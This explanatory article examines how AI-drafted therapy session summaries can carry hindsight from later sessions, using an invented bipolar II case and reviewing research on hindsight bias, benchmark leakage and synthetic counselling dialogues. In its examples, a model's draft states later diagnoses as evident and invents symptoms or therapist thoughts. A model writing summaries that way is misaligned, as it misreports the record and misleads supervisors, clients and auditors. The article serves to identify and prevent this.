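# Keeping AI-written clinical summaries to what was known at the time of the session

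## What a session summary may know, and what counts as hindsight

A session summary records what a client reported in one meeting with a clinician, what the clinician observed, how the clinician understood the problem at that point, and what the two planned to do next. Language models now draft these summaries, often after the treatment has moved on and with notes from later sessions in the same file, so a draft about an early session can contain knowledge that nobody had at that session. This can make the clinician look more perceptive than the record supports, by crediting them with an early insight, or negligent, by implying that they saw a warning and did nothing. This fault is called hindsight leakage. It occurs when information that became available after a session influences a text presented as the view at that session.

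Researchers have rarely looked for hindsight in therapy summaries. Most of the relevant evidence comes from hospital records, forecasting and fact-checking. Psychologists have studied hindsight bias in people for fifty years.

### The documents and their readers

The basic document is the progress note, which a clinician writes about a single contact with a client. The *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* (2024), the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' rulebook for its claims auditors, applies the term to any paper or electronic record of services that a physician or other licensed professional provided. A case summary covers a longer period, sometimes the whole treatment, for someone who did not attend the sessions, such as a new therapist or a psychiatrist. A supervisory report concerns the clinician as much as the client. The supervisor, a senior colleague who oversees the work,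 wants to know what the clinician noticed, when, and whether the plan made sense given that. Hindsight is most damaging in a supervisory report because the report's purpose is to judge decisions by the information the clinician had at the time.

American rules also recognise psychotherapy notes, a therapist's private analysis of the conversation, kept separate from the rest of the medical record. Auditors may never ask for these notes. But the definition excludes any summary of diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan, prognosis or progress, so the typical contents of a session summary go in the part of the record that outsiders can read.

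Clinical records have many such outside readers. The New York State Education Department, which licenses psychologists in that state, requires them to keep, for at least six years, a record that accurately reflects each patient's evaluation and treatment. Its guideline lists the record's uses as the client's own reference, continuing treatment by the same or another professional, insurance claims, court proceedings, and comparison with similar cases. It also lists refreshing the psychologist's own memory, so an error in an early summary can affect later treatment. The Royal College of Nursing's *Safe record keeping in nursing practice* adds audits and service reviews.

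The Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), which regulates practitioner psychologists in the United Kingdom, tells registrants in *Our expectations for your record keeping* to complete records "promptly and as soon as possible" after care, but acknowledges that people in busy front-line services struggle to find the time. The Trust's *Risk Management*, an advice page from a liability insurer for American psychologists, allows "a reasonable time" after the service. Someone might draft the summary of session 1 in week six because of a backlog, but the more ordinary reasons are that a case summary falls due when a client transfers or finishes, and a supervisory report at the end of a placement or after a complaint. By then the file holds everything that has happened since the session.

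### How a language model comes to write one

A language model writes a summary from its context, which is all the text it receives for the task: the instructions, the session notes, perhaps a transcript and a psychiatrist's letter. It computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, adds one of the likelier ones, and repeats the step on the lengthened text until the summary is complete. The probabilities also depend on training, in which developers adjusted the model's internal values until it predicted a vast body of existing writing well. Training gives the model general knowledge, including how textbooks describe bipolar disorder and how published case reports tend to unfold, but rarely anything about a particular private client. Facts from that client's later sessions therefore normally reach the draft through the context, while training supplies the associations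 that make an early remark and a late diagnosis fit together. The model processes the dates in the notes like any other text, and nothing in the procedure prevents it from using session 4 when it writes about session 1.

### A case in four sessions

In session 1, an invented client reports sleeping badly and says "I just can't switch off". Nothing new comes up in session 2. In session 3, her partner joins and describes a week in which the client hardly slept and was full of energy. At session 4, a psychiatrist's letter arrives with a diagnosis of bipolar II disorder, in which episodes of depression alternate with hypomania. Hypomania is a spell of several days of unusually high mood or energy and little need for sleep, and is milder than full mania. After session 4, the therapist asks a language model for a summary of session 1. The draft reads: "The client reported poor sleep ('I just can't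 switch off'). Early signs of hypomania were evident."

The client did say the quoted words, and a search of the transcript would find them, but the second sentence still relies on hindsight. At the end of session 1, a person who slept badly and couldn't switch off might have been worried about work, anxious, depressed, or simply a poor sleeper. Calling this hypomania means choosing one explanation among several, and the only grounds for choosing it came in sessions 3 and 4. The quotation supports the sentence about sleep and makes the sentence beside it seem supported too, so anyone who relies on quotation as a safeguard also needs to check how much the quoted words establish. The word "evident" makes things worse because it implies that the hypomania could be recognized in session 1. Even the psychiatrist's letter can't support that, since it may show that the sleeplessness was an early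 sign but not that anyone could have seen it as one at the time.

It is easy to confuse the date of an event, the date the therapist could first know of it (the availability time), and the date the therapist wrote it down. Suppose the restless week fell before session 1, but the therapist could not know of it until the partner described it, and may have written it down a day later. Only the availability time decides whether the information belongs in the session 1 assessment. By the same rule, if the therapist heard "I just can't switch off" in session 1 and typed it up a week later, the remark still counts as session 1 knowledge.

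### When a claim leaks

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, put this idea into exact form for another purpose. They test language models as forecasters on questions whose answers are already public, and they need to know whether a model's reasoning drew only on what was public at the pretended date of the forecast. They break the reasoning into claims, each a single checkable statement. With K(t) standing for everything publicly known by time t, a collection that can only grow, they give each claim c an earliest time:

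τ(c) = inf { t : c ∈ K(t), or c is derivable from K(t) }

τ(c) is the earliest time at which someone could have known or worked out the claim c. Timeless truths have τ(c) = −∞. A claim leaks if τ(c) is later than the reference date.

For a session summary, K(t) is not all public knowledge but what this clinician could know about this client by time t, plus the profession's general knowledge. The reference date becomes the session cutoff, and nothing learned after it may inform the assessment of that session. By then the clinician has the session's transcript, notes and questionnaires, plus whatever was already on file. A claim c leaks if τ(c) is later than the cutoff. A summary's leakage rate is the share of its claims that leak, so if two claims out of ten rest on later sessions, the rate is 20%. Zhang and colleagues also weight each claim by its influence on the forecast. Similar weighting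 makes sense for clinical summaries, because a date of birth learned after the session matters less than a diagnosis learned after it.

The difficult part of the definition is "derivable". Clinicians already know from textbooks that short sleep can accompany hypomania, so a summary of session 1 can say that the sleep complaint leaves hypomania open as one possibility among several. "Early signs of hypomania were evident" would leak, because a single remark about switching off doesn't support that conclusion, even with textbook knowledge. Competent clinicians would disagree about some cases between these two, for instance if the client had added in session 1 that she felt fresh after four hours' sleep. A forecasting researcher can often settle τ by looking up when a news story appeared, but with a clinical file somebody has to judge what the evidence to date supports.

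"The therapist considered hypomania" describes what the therapist thought, whereas "hypomania was one possibility" describes only what was consistent with the record. If the therapist neither noted nor voiced that thought, reporting it in the draft is fabrication, however reasonable the thought would have been.

Made-up claims also need separate treatment for a formal reason. If a statement never becomes part of what anyone knows, the set of times in the formula is empty, and by mathematical convention the earliest member of an empty set is plus infinity. Applied mechanically, the test would count every fabrication as a leak from the future. Zhang and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they tested three models on 827 forecasting questions that resolved after all three had finished training. The models could not have remembered the answers, yet when the only safeguard was an instruction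 to respect the date, they still showed weighted leakage rates of 0.2% to 0.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this leakage to fabrications that happened to carry future dates, such as an invented policy announcement. A checker should therefore ask first whether anything in the whole file supports a claim and, if so, when that support became available.

Both questions belong to the evidence-grounding problem, the difficulty of making every statement in a generated text follow from the permitted record and of showing that it does. Together with the way a statement is labelled, they sort the sentences that might turn up in the session 1 summary:

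| Sentence in the draft | Case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The client reported poor sleep and said she could not switch off." | Supported and timely | The session 1 transcript contains it |
| "Early signs of hypomania were evident." | Supported but late | The case for hypomania rests on sessions 3 and 4 |
| "The client described racing thoughts." | Invented | No session contains it |
| "Added after session 4: given the diagnosis, the poor sleep may have been an early sign." | Openly labelled as retrospective | The reader can see when the knowledge arrived |

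A late claim needs to be moved to the right session or deleted, an invented one needs to be deleted wherever it appears, and a labelled one can stay. In practice, these categories can overlap. Racing thoughts are a textbook feature of hypomania, so a model with the psychiatrist's letter in its context is more likely to add them to a summary than a model without it. A sentence can therefore be both invented and shaped by hindsight.

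This sorting cannot catch hindsight in the choice of what to include. A draft could report the sleep complaint but leave out the argument with her sister and the trouble at work, which took up most of session 1. Everything in the draft would be true and known at the time, but the selection would still be based entirely on session 4. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, found the same limit in hospital records. They could not tell from the text alone whether a patient had reported a symptom on arrival or an author who knew the answer had selected it.

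### The legitimate late entry

Clinicians learn things after a session that bear on it, and record-keeping rules give them a way to add that information. CMS expects clinicians to document a service at the time they provide it. If they add or correct an entry later, they should mark the change clearly and permanently, and its date and author "should be identifiable". A signed statement submitted later can identify an illegible signature on a plan of care, but it can't be used to backdate the plan. Fraud investigators look for "excessive late entries" as a possible sign of falsification.

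CMS's earlier *Update for Amendments, Corrections and Delayed Entries in Medical Documentation* (2012) also required amendments to leave the original content identifiable. CMS told auditors to disregard entries that broke the rules, such as an undated, unsigned note in a margin, even if that meant refusing payment. The current text, in force since June 2024, no longer explicitly requires preserving the original. Doing so is still good practice for a session summary, because a supervisor who sees only the amended version cannot tell what the clinician thought before.

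These rules cover payment in one country, but nurses in the United Kingdom have a similar professional rule. Paragraph 10.1 of their Code requires them to complete records at the time or as soon as possible afterwards, "recording if the notes are written sometime after the event" (reproduced in *NMC Code*, a page from NIPEC, Northern Ireland's council for nursing practice and education).

Under rules like these, the therapist in the invented case can simply leave the session 1 summary at "poor sleep, cause unclear" and put an addendum beneath it, with the later date and the therapist's name, stating that the diagnosis puts the sleep complaint in a new light. The addendum has its own cutoff, the day the therapist wrote it, so nothing in it counts as hindsight.

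However, the rules don't fully cover machine drafting. They require a date for the entry, but leakage depends on when the information behind each claim became known. A therapist could date the model's draft honestly, sign it, mark it as a late entry, and still file an account of session 1 that contains the hypomania sentence. A reader would know from the label that the text was written after session 4, but not which sentences depend on that session.

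### People do it too

A therapist who wrote the session 1 summary by hand after session 4 would also be tempted to use what they had learned in later sessions, and probably wouldn't notice doing so. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper that started research on hindsight bias, describes three experiments with Israeli students. Two of the four events used in the experiments were psychotherapy cases.

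In the first experiment, students read a description of about 150 words and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had really happened, and for three of those groups the sentence was false. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told that an outcome had occurred rated it likelier than the uninformed students did, by 10.8 percentage points on average and by as much as 23.4. Since every group read the same description, the report itself made the outcome seem likelier, and false reports did so as well as true ones. In the case of a Mrs Dewar, the report of her actual outcome raised its estimated probability from 34.4% to 46.1%, and the report of an outcome that never happened raised its probability from 26.6% to 43.1%.

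Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter to people, which is the selection problem in the session 1 summary. Students read a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and rated the relevance of each detail on a seven-point scale. The detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 4.28 among students told no outcome, 5.78 among those told the British won and 4.11 among those told the Gurkhas won.

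One could object that learning from outcomes is rational. A psychiatrist's diagnosis is evidence about what a sleepless month meant, and Fischhoff grants that a judge who had seen several near-identical wars would be right to revise the odds after another one. The second experiment partly answers this objection, because it asked 80 students to read an outcome and then answer as they would have if they had not known it. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points, not significantly less than the 10.8 of the first experiment. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered, and the gain was 8.7 points. A supervisor has a similar task when reconstructing what someone else could see at the time.

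The size of the effect is still uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one successful repetition and two failed ones. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 Brazilians, found no significant difference, and put the pooled effect at 0.12. But the evidence for hindsight bias no longer depends on those student questionnaires. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports the bias in a wide variety of laboratory and real-world settings. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might.

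*Hindsight bias redefined* (Fessel, Epstude and Roese, 2009) suggests what that reconstruction could involve. People judged how likely an outcome was at successive points in a video or short story, some before learning the outcome and some after. Those who were looking back knew that the outcome had been uncertain earlier, and they were about right on how fast certainty grew, but they got the timing wrong. The hypomania sentence contains the same error, because it places a real growth in understanding in the wrong session.

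Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, gave 90 participants short scenarios with the actual outcome printed underneath and told them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that outcome averaged 58.85%. When the same people then saw the same scenario without the outcome line, their average fell to 49.22%, almost the same as the 49.83% given by participants who had never seen the outcome. They had not forgotten the outcome in the minute between, so the bias seems to have depended a good deal on whether the answer was on the page in front of them. Two weeks later, their estimates followed whichever answer they had given last, biased or not. If clinicians behave in the same way, a therapist who approves a summary containing later information could come to remember it as what they thought at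 the time.

Unlike those participants, the doctors in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) were judging a colleague's work. The study gave 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, four short cases describing the care provided, and randomly assigned each case a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. In a case of abdominal pain, 84% of the doctors who saw no outcome called the care adequate, as did 88% of those who read that the patient recovered, but only 44% of those who read of a bad outcome did. Doctors in this last group also put the prior likelihood of a bad outcome at 32.4%, against 14.9% among those who saw no outcome. A good outcome could also raise ratings. In a chest pain case chosen as an example of poor care, 24% found the care adequate when the patient did well, against 8% when no outcome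 was given. The doctors' years of experience made no difference.

A fourth case, a headache that the doctors had treated excellently, showed no effect. The researchers suggest that its bad outcome was so rare that every reader recognised it as bad luck. If so, hindsight would most affect judgments of middling and ambiguous care, and early therapy sessions are full of ambiguity.

The closest precedent comes from psychiatry. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias in the Process*, held focus groups with doctors in north-west England and north Wales. Every group discussed the same case, based on a published investigation into a homicide, without knowing how it ended. Halfway through, the facilitators told each group one of three endings: the patient had died by suicide, had killed someone, or had come to no harm and done none. The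 doctors mostly stood by the management plans they had favoured, but their reading of the case changed. Groups told of no adverse outcome thought much better of the original plan than they had before. Groups told of a homicide went back to the letter describing the patient, which had been available from the start, and drew out passages about risk to others that they had given less attention earlier. These results are preliminary and qualitative, so they can't be compared numerically with the Dutch ones.

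## How later facts enter through the source documents

In the invented case, the therapist could remove the notes of sessions 2 to 4 and the psychiatrist's letter from the file before asking the model to summarise session 1. The draft could still contain hindsight if the therapist wrote or edited the session 1 note after the letter arrived. The note itself may then include later knowledge, which the model would copy into the summary without inventing anything.

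Some source documents are retrospective, meaning that someone wrote them after learning the outcome. In hospitals the usual example is the discharge summary. It opens with a history of the illness, which a doctor writes at the end of the stay, when the diagnosis is settled and the next doctor wants to know how it came about. Published case reports go further, because authors often choose a case for its outcome and have several pages to make the early sessions lead up to it. Ordinary therapy files contain less obvious examples. A therapist may finish the note for session 1 two weeks late, under the date of the session. Or someone may reword the client's standing history after a diagnosis, so that "moody in her twenties" becomes "probable hypomanic episodes in her twenties", and later documents copy the new phrase.

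A date filter, which drops every document dated after the session cutoff, works poorly for notes written late. It keeps a late note that carries the session's date but drops one that carries the date it was written, because documents rarely record when each fact became available.

### Four versions of the same admission

Zhu and colleagues measured how much later information discharge summaries reveal, in an audit of tests for diagnostic AI that they call HINDAUDIT. Developers of these tests often have a language model write a short opening description of a patient from the discharge summary of a real hospital stay. They then score other models on whether they reach the right diagnosis starting from that description. The writing step resembles the therapist's request, since both call for an account of an early moment drawn from a document finished later.

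The records came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified patient records from one American medical centre. Zhu and colleagues selected 27,489 emergency admissions, one per patient, across the 50 most common groups of diagnoses. For the main comparison, they used 1,053 of these admissions and gave four language models four different texts about each patient. The models had to pick one of the 50 groups, with no worked examples. The table gives their average accuracy, in per cent, and the averages for two further runs described below.

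| Text about the patient | What it contains | Main run | Diagnosis terms deleted | Held-out patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint only | Sex and main complaint on arrival | 25.2 | 20.1 | 23.5 |
| Presentation-time record | The same, plus vital signs, pain score and urgency from triage, and allergies, past illnesses and family history | 25.4 | 21.4 | 25.0 |
| Benchmark-style summary | A model's account of the time before hospital, written from the retrospective record and discarded if it stated the diagnosis | 39.7 | 36.1 | 36.2 |
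| Discharge history | The part of the discharge summary that precedes the physical examination | 45.3 | 41.7 | 43.1 |

The models were right 14.2 percentage points more often with the benchmark-style summary than with the presentation-time record, and 19.8 points more often with the discharge history. The gaps were larger for a fifth model, from another developer (16.7 and 22.1 points), and for a simple statistical classifier that only weighs which words occur (14.9 and 21.9 points), so the effect doesn't depend on anything peculiar to language models. Adding vital signs and past illnesses to the bare complaint made almost no difference to accuracy. The advantage of the later texts must therefore come mostly from how they describe the present illness.

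Zhu and colleagues tested whether the models read prose better than a triage form. They had the model that wrote the benchmark-style summaries rewrite the presentation-time record as a narrative, under the same instruction. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, which left gaps of 13.2 and 18.8 points across five models. The rewriting also introduced diagnosis terms into some texts (531 of 1,635 contained one, against 450 before), which should have helped the narrative version if anything. The control matches the summaries in style but not in length or amount of information.

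Another reason to treat the result with some suspicion is that Zhu and colleagues were looking for something else. In many of these tests a second model, the simulator, makes up results for examinations that the patient never had. It usually sees the final diagnosis, and developers worry that its results will reveal the answer. Zhu and colleagues found no such leak into laboratory results in five tests, each with its decision rule written down in advance, and telling the simulator the diagnosis made its results at most 1.4 points more revealing. A sixth test, on the benchmark-style summaries, also came out negative, but only because it compared the average confidence of two classifiers, one of which was consistently less confident. The classifier that read the summaries was 13.4 points more accurate than the other.

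Zhu and colleagues first found the gap in the case text through exploratory analysis, then set a criterion for a replication before running it. Both gaps had to be statistically clear and at least 5 points wide among 1,091 patients whom no language model had yet diagnosed. The gaps were 11.1 and 18.1 points. These patients came from the same hospital and were selected in the same way, so the replication rules out a fluke of the first sample but not a peculiarity of that hospital's records. Rewording the prompt for one of the four models also shrank its gaps, to 10.0 and 7.1 points.

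Access to real test results narrowed the difference but didn't eliminate it. Six models that could order up to eight examinations before deciding still scored 7.2 points higher when they started from the benchmark-style summary and 12.5 points higher when they started from the discharge history. Their ranking barely changed, which is reassuring for anyone using such a test to choose between models, but it doesn't help a supervisor who wants to know how clear a particular case was at the time.

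### Why deleting the diagnosis leaves the gap

Removing the name of the illness did not close the gaps in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues first used a filter from DiagGym, an existing test environment, that checks whether a summary directly states the diagnosis. It rejected 34.6% of the summaries, but 46.9% of those that passed still contained a diagnosis word. The researchers then deleted diagnosis terms from all four texts. Accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points on each, and the gaps stayed at 14.8 and 20.3 points.

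This is because some of the remaining words still point to particular conditions. "Melena", the medical term for black stools, points to bleeding in the gut, and "flatus" points to a blocked intestine, because doctors who suspect a blockage ask whether the patient is still passing gas. Neither word would appear on a list of disease names. Zhu and colleagues then also deleted words about investigations, treatment, the hospital stay and the patient's history, all at once, and the word-based classifier still identified 49.9% of cases, compared with 35.8% from the complaint alone.

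The same would happen in the invented case. A therapist who writes up session 1 after reading the psychiatrist's letter might avoid the words "bipolar" and "hypomania" but still record that the client "slept little, spoke quickly and mentioned two new projects" and leave out the client's quarrel with her sister. A model that summarises this note cannot include the quarrel.

Replacing the name of a diagnosis with a placeholder can be worse than leaving it in. *MMRareBench* (2026), a test of rare-disease diagnosis, replaces the diagnosis and its listed synonyms with a placeholder in two of its task types. When Zhu and colleagues tried placeholders, their word-based classifier improved from 49.1% to 52.5% on the summaries and from 55.9% to 57.4% on the discharge histories. Deleting the names left its scores about the same. The placeholders probably helped because they show how often and where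 doctors named the illness, which differs between illnesses. The choice made little difference to the two language models they checked, but a human reader who saw a blacked-out word in a session note would surely wonder what it was.

*VeriDx* (2026), a system for step-by-step diagnosis, avoids the marker by asking a model whether the opening description states the confirmed diagnosis and deleting the phrase if it does. Evidence from HINDAUDIT suggests that this leaves most of the problem in place.

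### How much of the gap is hindsight

Nobody knows the true figures, and Zhu and colleagues say that theirs are an upper bound. MIMIC-IV contains no notes that emergency doctors wrote while taking a patient's history. The presentation-time record therefore lacks the conversation in which the patient would have explained what had happened.

Their example is an invented 68-year-old woman. The triage record gives her complaint as weakness. A summary drawn from the discharge record describes two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen for a painful knee. She could have told a doctor both things within five minutes of arriving, in which case they are ordinary early facts that triage missed. Or the writer may have picked them out of a longer conversation because by then everyone knew she had been bleeding. Both kinds of case contribute to the gap of 14 to 20 points, in unknown proportions.

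Hindsight could also make the measured gap too small, because the presentation-time record takes its account of past illnesses from the discharge summary. Of these records, 32% contain a diagnosis term, partly because patients arrive with known chronic conditions. The effect is probably slight, since everything in the record beyond sex and complaint raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

A more serious limit for therapy is that Zhu and colleagues excluded mental and behavioural disorders, along with injuries, transfers and admissions after a procedure, so none of the percentages comes from patients admitted for a psychiatric condition. The benchmark-style summary helped most with conditions that doctors usually confirm by imaging or a procedure, such as intestinal obstruction (48 points) and stroke from a blocked vessel (34 points). It did not help where the diagnosis mostly restates the complaint,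 as with headache or nausea. This pattern gives a weak hint of what to expect for psychiatric diagnoses. A diagnosis of insomnia in someone who complains of poor sleep resembles the headache cases. Bipolar II disorder, which depends on a history that emerges over time, seems closer to the obstruction cases, but this is an analogy and nobody has measured it.

If somebody recorded session 1, the therapist has a contemporaneous document that MIMIC-IV lacks: the transcript. A supervisor can compare a note written late with the transcript to see which of the note's details the client gave and which details the note left out.

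### Treatments, reference works and tidy symptom lists

*Auditing evaluation artifacts and data leakage* (Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Zhu and colleagues name as the closest work to their own, showed that language models infer the diagnosis of a rare disease from treatments mentioned in the retrospective account of the case. Some rare diseases have a therapy that doctors use for little else, so mentioning the drug nearly identifies the disease. Treatment mattered much less in the emergency cases, where deleting treatment words alone changed the classifier's accuracy by less than one point.

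A psychiatric drug is probably partial evidence of a diagnosis. Lithium suggests bipolar disorder far more strongly than a common antidepressant suggests any one condition. Many record systems print the current medication list at the top of every document, so a therapist who exports the session 1 note after session 4 may give the model a prescription that did not exist at session 1, even if they leave out the psychiatrist's letter.

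Reference works can also bring later facts into a summary. Programs that diagnose rare diseases often rely on the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of symptoms with lists of which diseases produce them. Curators compile those lists partly from published case reports, and researchers then test the programs on patients from the same reports. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the patient and the edition of the lists fixed and removed only the clues linked to that patient's own case report. Diagnostic performance fell sharply. Removing evidence for competing diseases or adding made-up symptoms did not have this effect. Some of the deleted clues may also have had support from other sources, so the experiment shows that the programs depended on the report, but not that they couldn't reason without it. A clinic could create the same problem by giving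 its model a library of past case write-ups that includes this client's.

A source document can introduce hindsight simply by being complete. After a diagnosis, a curator can list the patient's symptoms fully and precisely, whereas the doctor who first met the patient had a partial, vaguer list. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports a simulation of that earlier state in which findings were removed from 2,000 cases, starting with the most distinctive. With 30% of the findings gone, a program that matches symptoms to diseases ranked the right ultra-rare disease first in 16.6% of cases instead of 25.6%. A large language model dropped from 18.6% to 5.6%. This is a deliberate worst case, since real doctors don't systematically miss the most telling signs, but it suggests how much can depend on a few details that someone writing after the diagnosis would be sure to include.

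### Notes from before the outcome

Progress notes written day by day should be less likely than a discharge summary to include later facts. In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) used such notes from one academic medical centre to predict whether patients would go home the day after planned spine surgery. For patients who did, they used only notes from the day of the operation.

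Cho and colleagues first trained a language model on the unmasked notes, then used SHAP to measure how much each word contributed to its predictions. Words about discharge and the upcoming change of care repeatedly ranked as the most influential, even though every note had passed the date filter. The researchers then masked words that were both in the top 1% by influence and on a prepared list of discharge terms, and retrained the model on the masked notes. The retrained model separated the two groups of patients slightly less well (0.85 instead of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but its probabilities were somewhat closer to actual outcomes. It also identified only 57% of the patients who went home, down from 68%.

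In a second experiment, which combined notes with structured data such as age and type of operation, masking seems to have hurt predictions much more. The best model had caught 51 of 70 next-day discharges before masking, but afterwards it no longer predicted a next-day discharge for anyone. This comparison is hard to trust because the two runs cannot have used the same mix of patients. In the unmasked run 22% of patients went home the next day, while the figures for the masked run imply only about 4%.

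The selection of notes can also reveal later facts. For patients who stayed longer, Cho and colleagues used notes up to two days before discharge, so the discharge date determined which notes the model received. A note from the third day in hospital shows that the patient did not go home on the second, whatever the note contains. Someone assembling the file for a session 1 summary can make the same mistake by choosing earlier documents because they later turned out to matter.

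Many of the words that Cho and colleagues masked, however, would be legitimate in a session summary. A surgeon who writes "home tomorrow" on the day of the operation is recording what they expect that day. A prediction model that relies on the phrase is useless for forecasting because it only repeats the staff's plan, but the phrase contains no later information. Similarly, a session 1 note containing "consider referral to psychiatry" is evidence of what the therapist thought in session 1, and the summary should keep it. A filter that removed words about the future would delete the best evidence that a clinician had been alert. The phrase is hindsight only if the therapist added it later, and the record's edit history, if the system keeps one, is a better way to detect that than the wording.

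### Therapy sessions rebuilt from finished cases

Real therapy transcripts are private and scarce, so researchers who want to train or test an AI counsellor often make up the dialogue from other documents. In *PsychEval*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned each of 369 case reports from Chinese psychology journals into a course of six to ten sessions, 2,798 sessions in all. The people who wrote the case reports already knew what had happened by the last session, so the dialogue for a first session can include facts that emerged only later.

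A language model first extracts a client profile from the finished report. The profile covers personal history, the presenting problem, formative experiences and items specific to the school of therapy, such as core beliefs in cognitive behavioural therapy. The model then uses the profile and the report to plan the whole treatment. For each session, the plan sets out a theme, the relevant parts of the profile, quotations or tasks from the case, a clinical rationale and the ideas the client should learn. Next, the system writes the dialogue, with the counsellor's private reasoning before each remark. After every session, it writes a clinical summary, adds new disclosures to the profile and checks progress against the plan.

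Pan and colleagues saw the risk of hindsight and set two rules for the planning step. The timeline constraint requires the plan to move forward in order "without foreseeing future events". The completeness constraint lets the model infer details missing from the report. The second rule makes the first harder to follow, because case reports usually contain little about the first session. The model has to fill in the gaps, and its only source on this particular client is the rest of the report. The timeline constraint also doesn't cover later understanding, such as a diagnosis. If the invented client became a published case of bipolar II disorder, a plan could keep the partner's visit in session 3 and the letter in session 4, as the rule requires, and still have the counsellor ask three well-aimed questions about sleep and energy in session 1.

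The published statistics are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. Plans for the opening stage, which lasts 1.84 sessions on average, draw on 7.47 items from the client profile per session, compared with 3.98 in the middle stage and 3.14 in the last. Opening sessions also have the most objectives, 8.56 against 6.64 at the end. Pan and colleagues take this pattern as a sign of realism, which is reasonable because counsellors do gather most of the background at the start. But a real client in a first session also brings up matters that lead nowhere, and forgets or hides some that turn out to be central. A profile extracted from a finished report leaves out most of the matters that led nowhere but includes all the central ones. The early dialogues therefore probably focus too closely on what turned out to matter, and the counsellor gets to the point sooner than the real one did.

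None of the quality scores would reveal this. They measure the working relationship, the counsellor's technique and the client's improvement from session to session, and a counsellor who seemed to anticipate later facts would probably do well on all of them. A version of HINDAUDIT would be more informative. It would give a model only the first session, ask it to guess how the therapist finally understood the case, and compare its success on the rebuilt PsychEval dialogues with its success on transcripts of real first sessions. If the rebuilt sessions proved much easier, a model trained on them could learn that first sessions normally foreshadow the outcome, and might write summaries that do the same.

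Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran part of such a check on counselling material in *Note2Narr*. They generated 981 dialogues from counsellors' notes on 224 students at a Chinese university. During generation, a supervising model compared each exchange with the student's recorded diagnosis and rewrote passages that did not fit it. When the researchers masked disease names, severity terms and other diagnostic expressions, classifiers predicted the students' problems from the dialogues almost as well as before. The best score was 0.405 out of 1, and masking changed scores by at most 0.005. Chen and colleagues conclude that the dialogues carry psychological information beyond the diagnostic wording. But the supervising model had fitted the whole conversation to the diagnosis, so hindsight in the unmasked text would produce the same result.

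## How later knowledge shapes a model's judgement and wording

Suppose the therapist wrote every note on the day of the session, the transcript of session 1 is complete, and nobody has reworded the client's history. The therapist asks for the view at session 1, and the model has the whole treatment file in its context, including the psychiatrist's letter. Even with these clean source documents, later knowledge can alter the draft in at least five ways, most of which leave no misdated fact for a checker to find.

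The examples below add one detail to the invented case: at the end of session 1, the therapist suggested a sleep diary.

| Effect | What the draft might contain | What session 1 supports |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a later fact | "The client has bipolar II disorder." | No diagnosis |
| Choosing early remarks by their later importance | Three sentences about sleep, none about her sister or her job | The sister and the job took up most of the hour |
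| Naming an ambiguous remark by its later meaning | "She reported a reduced need for sleep." | She slept badly and could not switch off |
| Raising certainty | "The picture clearly suggested a mood disorder." | A mood disorder was one possibility among several |
| Judging the clinician by the outcome | "The therapist overlooked the warning signs and offered only a sleep diary." | A diary was a reasonable first step for unexplained poor sleep |

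*Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura, Kumar, Kadam and Weiss, 2026), a Machine Learning for Health symposium paper, studied the general question directly. Zhu and colleagues describe it as work on hindsight bias in a model that is shown future data, whereas their own study audits how developers build test cases. Ling's *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) cites it alongside Fischhoff's 1975 experiments as evidence that access to an outcome or to future information can alter later judgements. Neither citation gives the size of the effect or separates its forms, so the evidence on each form has to come from related tasks.

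A later fact stated outright is the easiest to catch, because a checker can look up when it entered the file. The scoring guide for *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which builds timelines of psychiatric patients' histories from hospital notes, covers whether a summary keeps the relevant mental-health and social events without distortion and whether it places them accurately in time. A draft that moved the bipolar diagnosis to session 1 would fail on timing, but one that left out the sister might well pass, since someone who knows the diagnosis may not consider a family quarrel relevant.

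### True remarks, chosen late

In Ling's own experiments, a few true facts led to the right diagnosis much more often when the model picking them had seen the whole case. The main comparison used GPT-5.5 on 181 diagnostic cases. In the foresight condition, the model asked for facts one at a time, without knowing what the answers would be. In the hindsight condition, it read the completed case, minus the official diagnosis, and picked out the most useful facts. A fresh call to the model then made a diagnosis from those facts alone. After three requests in foresight, the diagnosis was right in 33.1% of cases, compared with 73.5% for three facts picked in hindsight. After a single request, it was right in 18.8% of cases, compared with 55.8% for a single fact picked in hindsight.

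Part of the difference arose because many requests produced no new facts. Three requests yielded an average of 2.09. When Ling cut the hindsight selection to the same number of facts in each case, accuracy was still 63.0%. The choice of facts mattered more than their order. Rearranging the same facts raised a combined accuracy score by 9.3 points, and replacing them with the hindsight selection raised it by a further 26.7.

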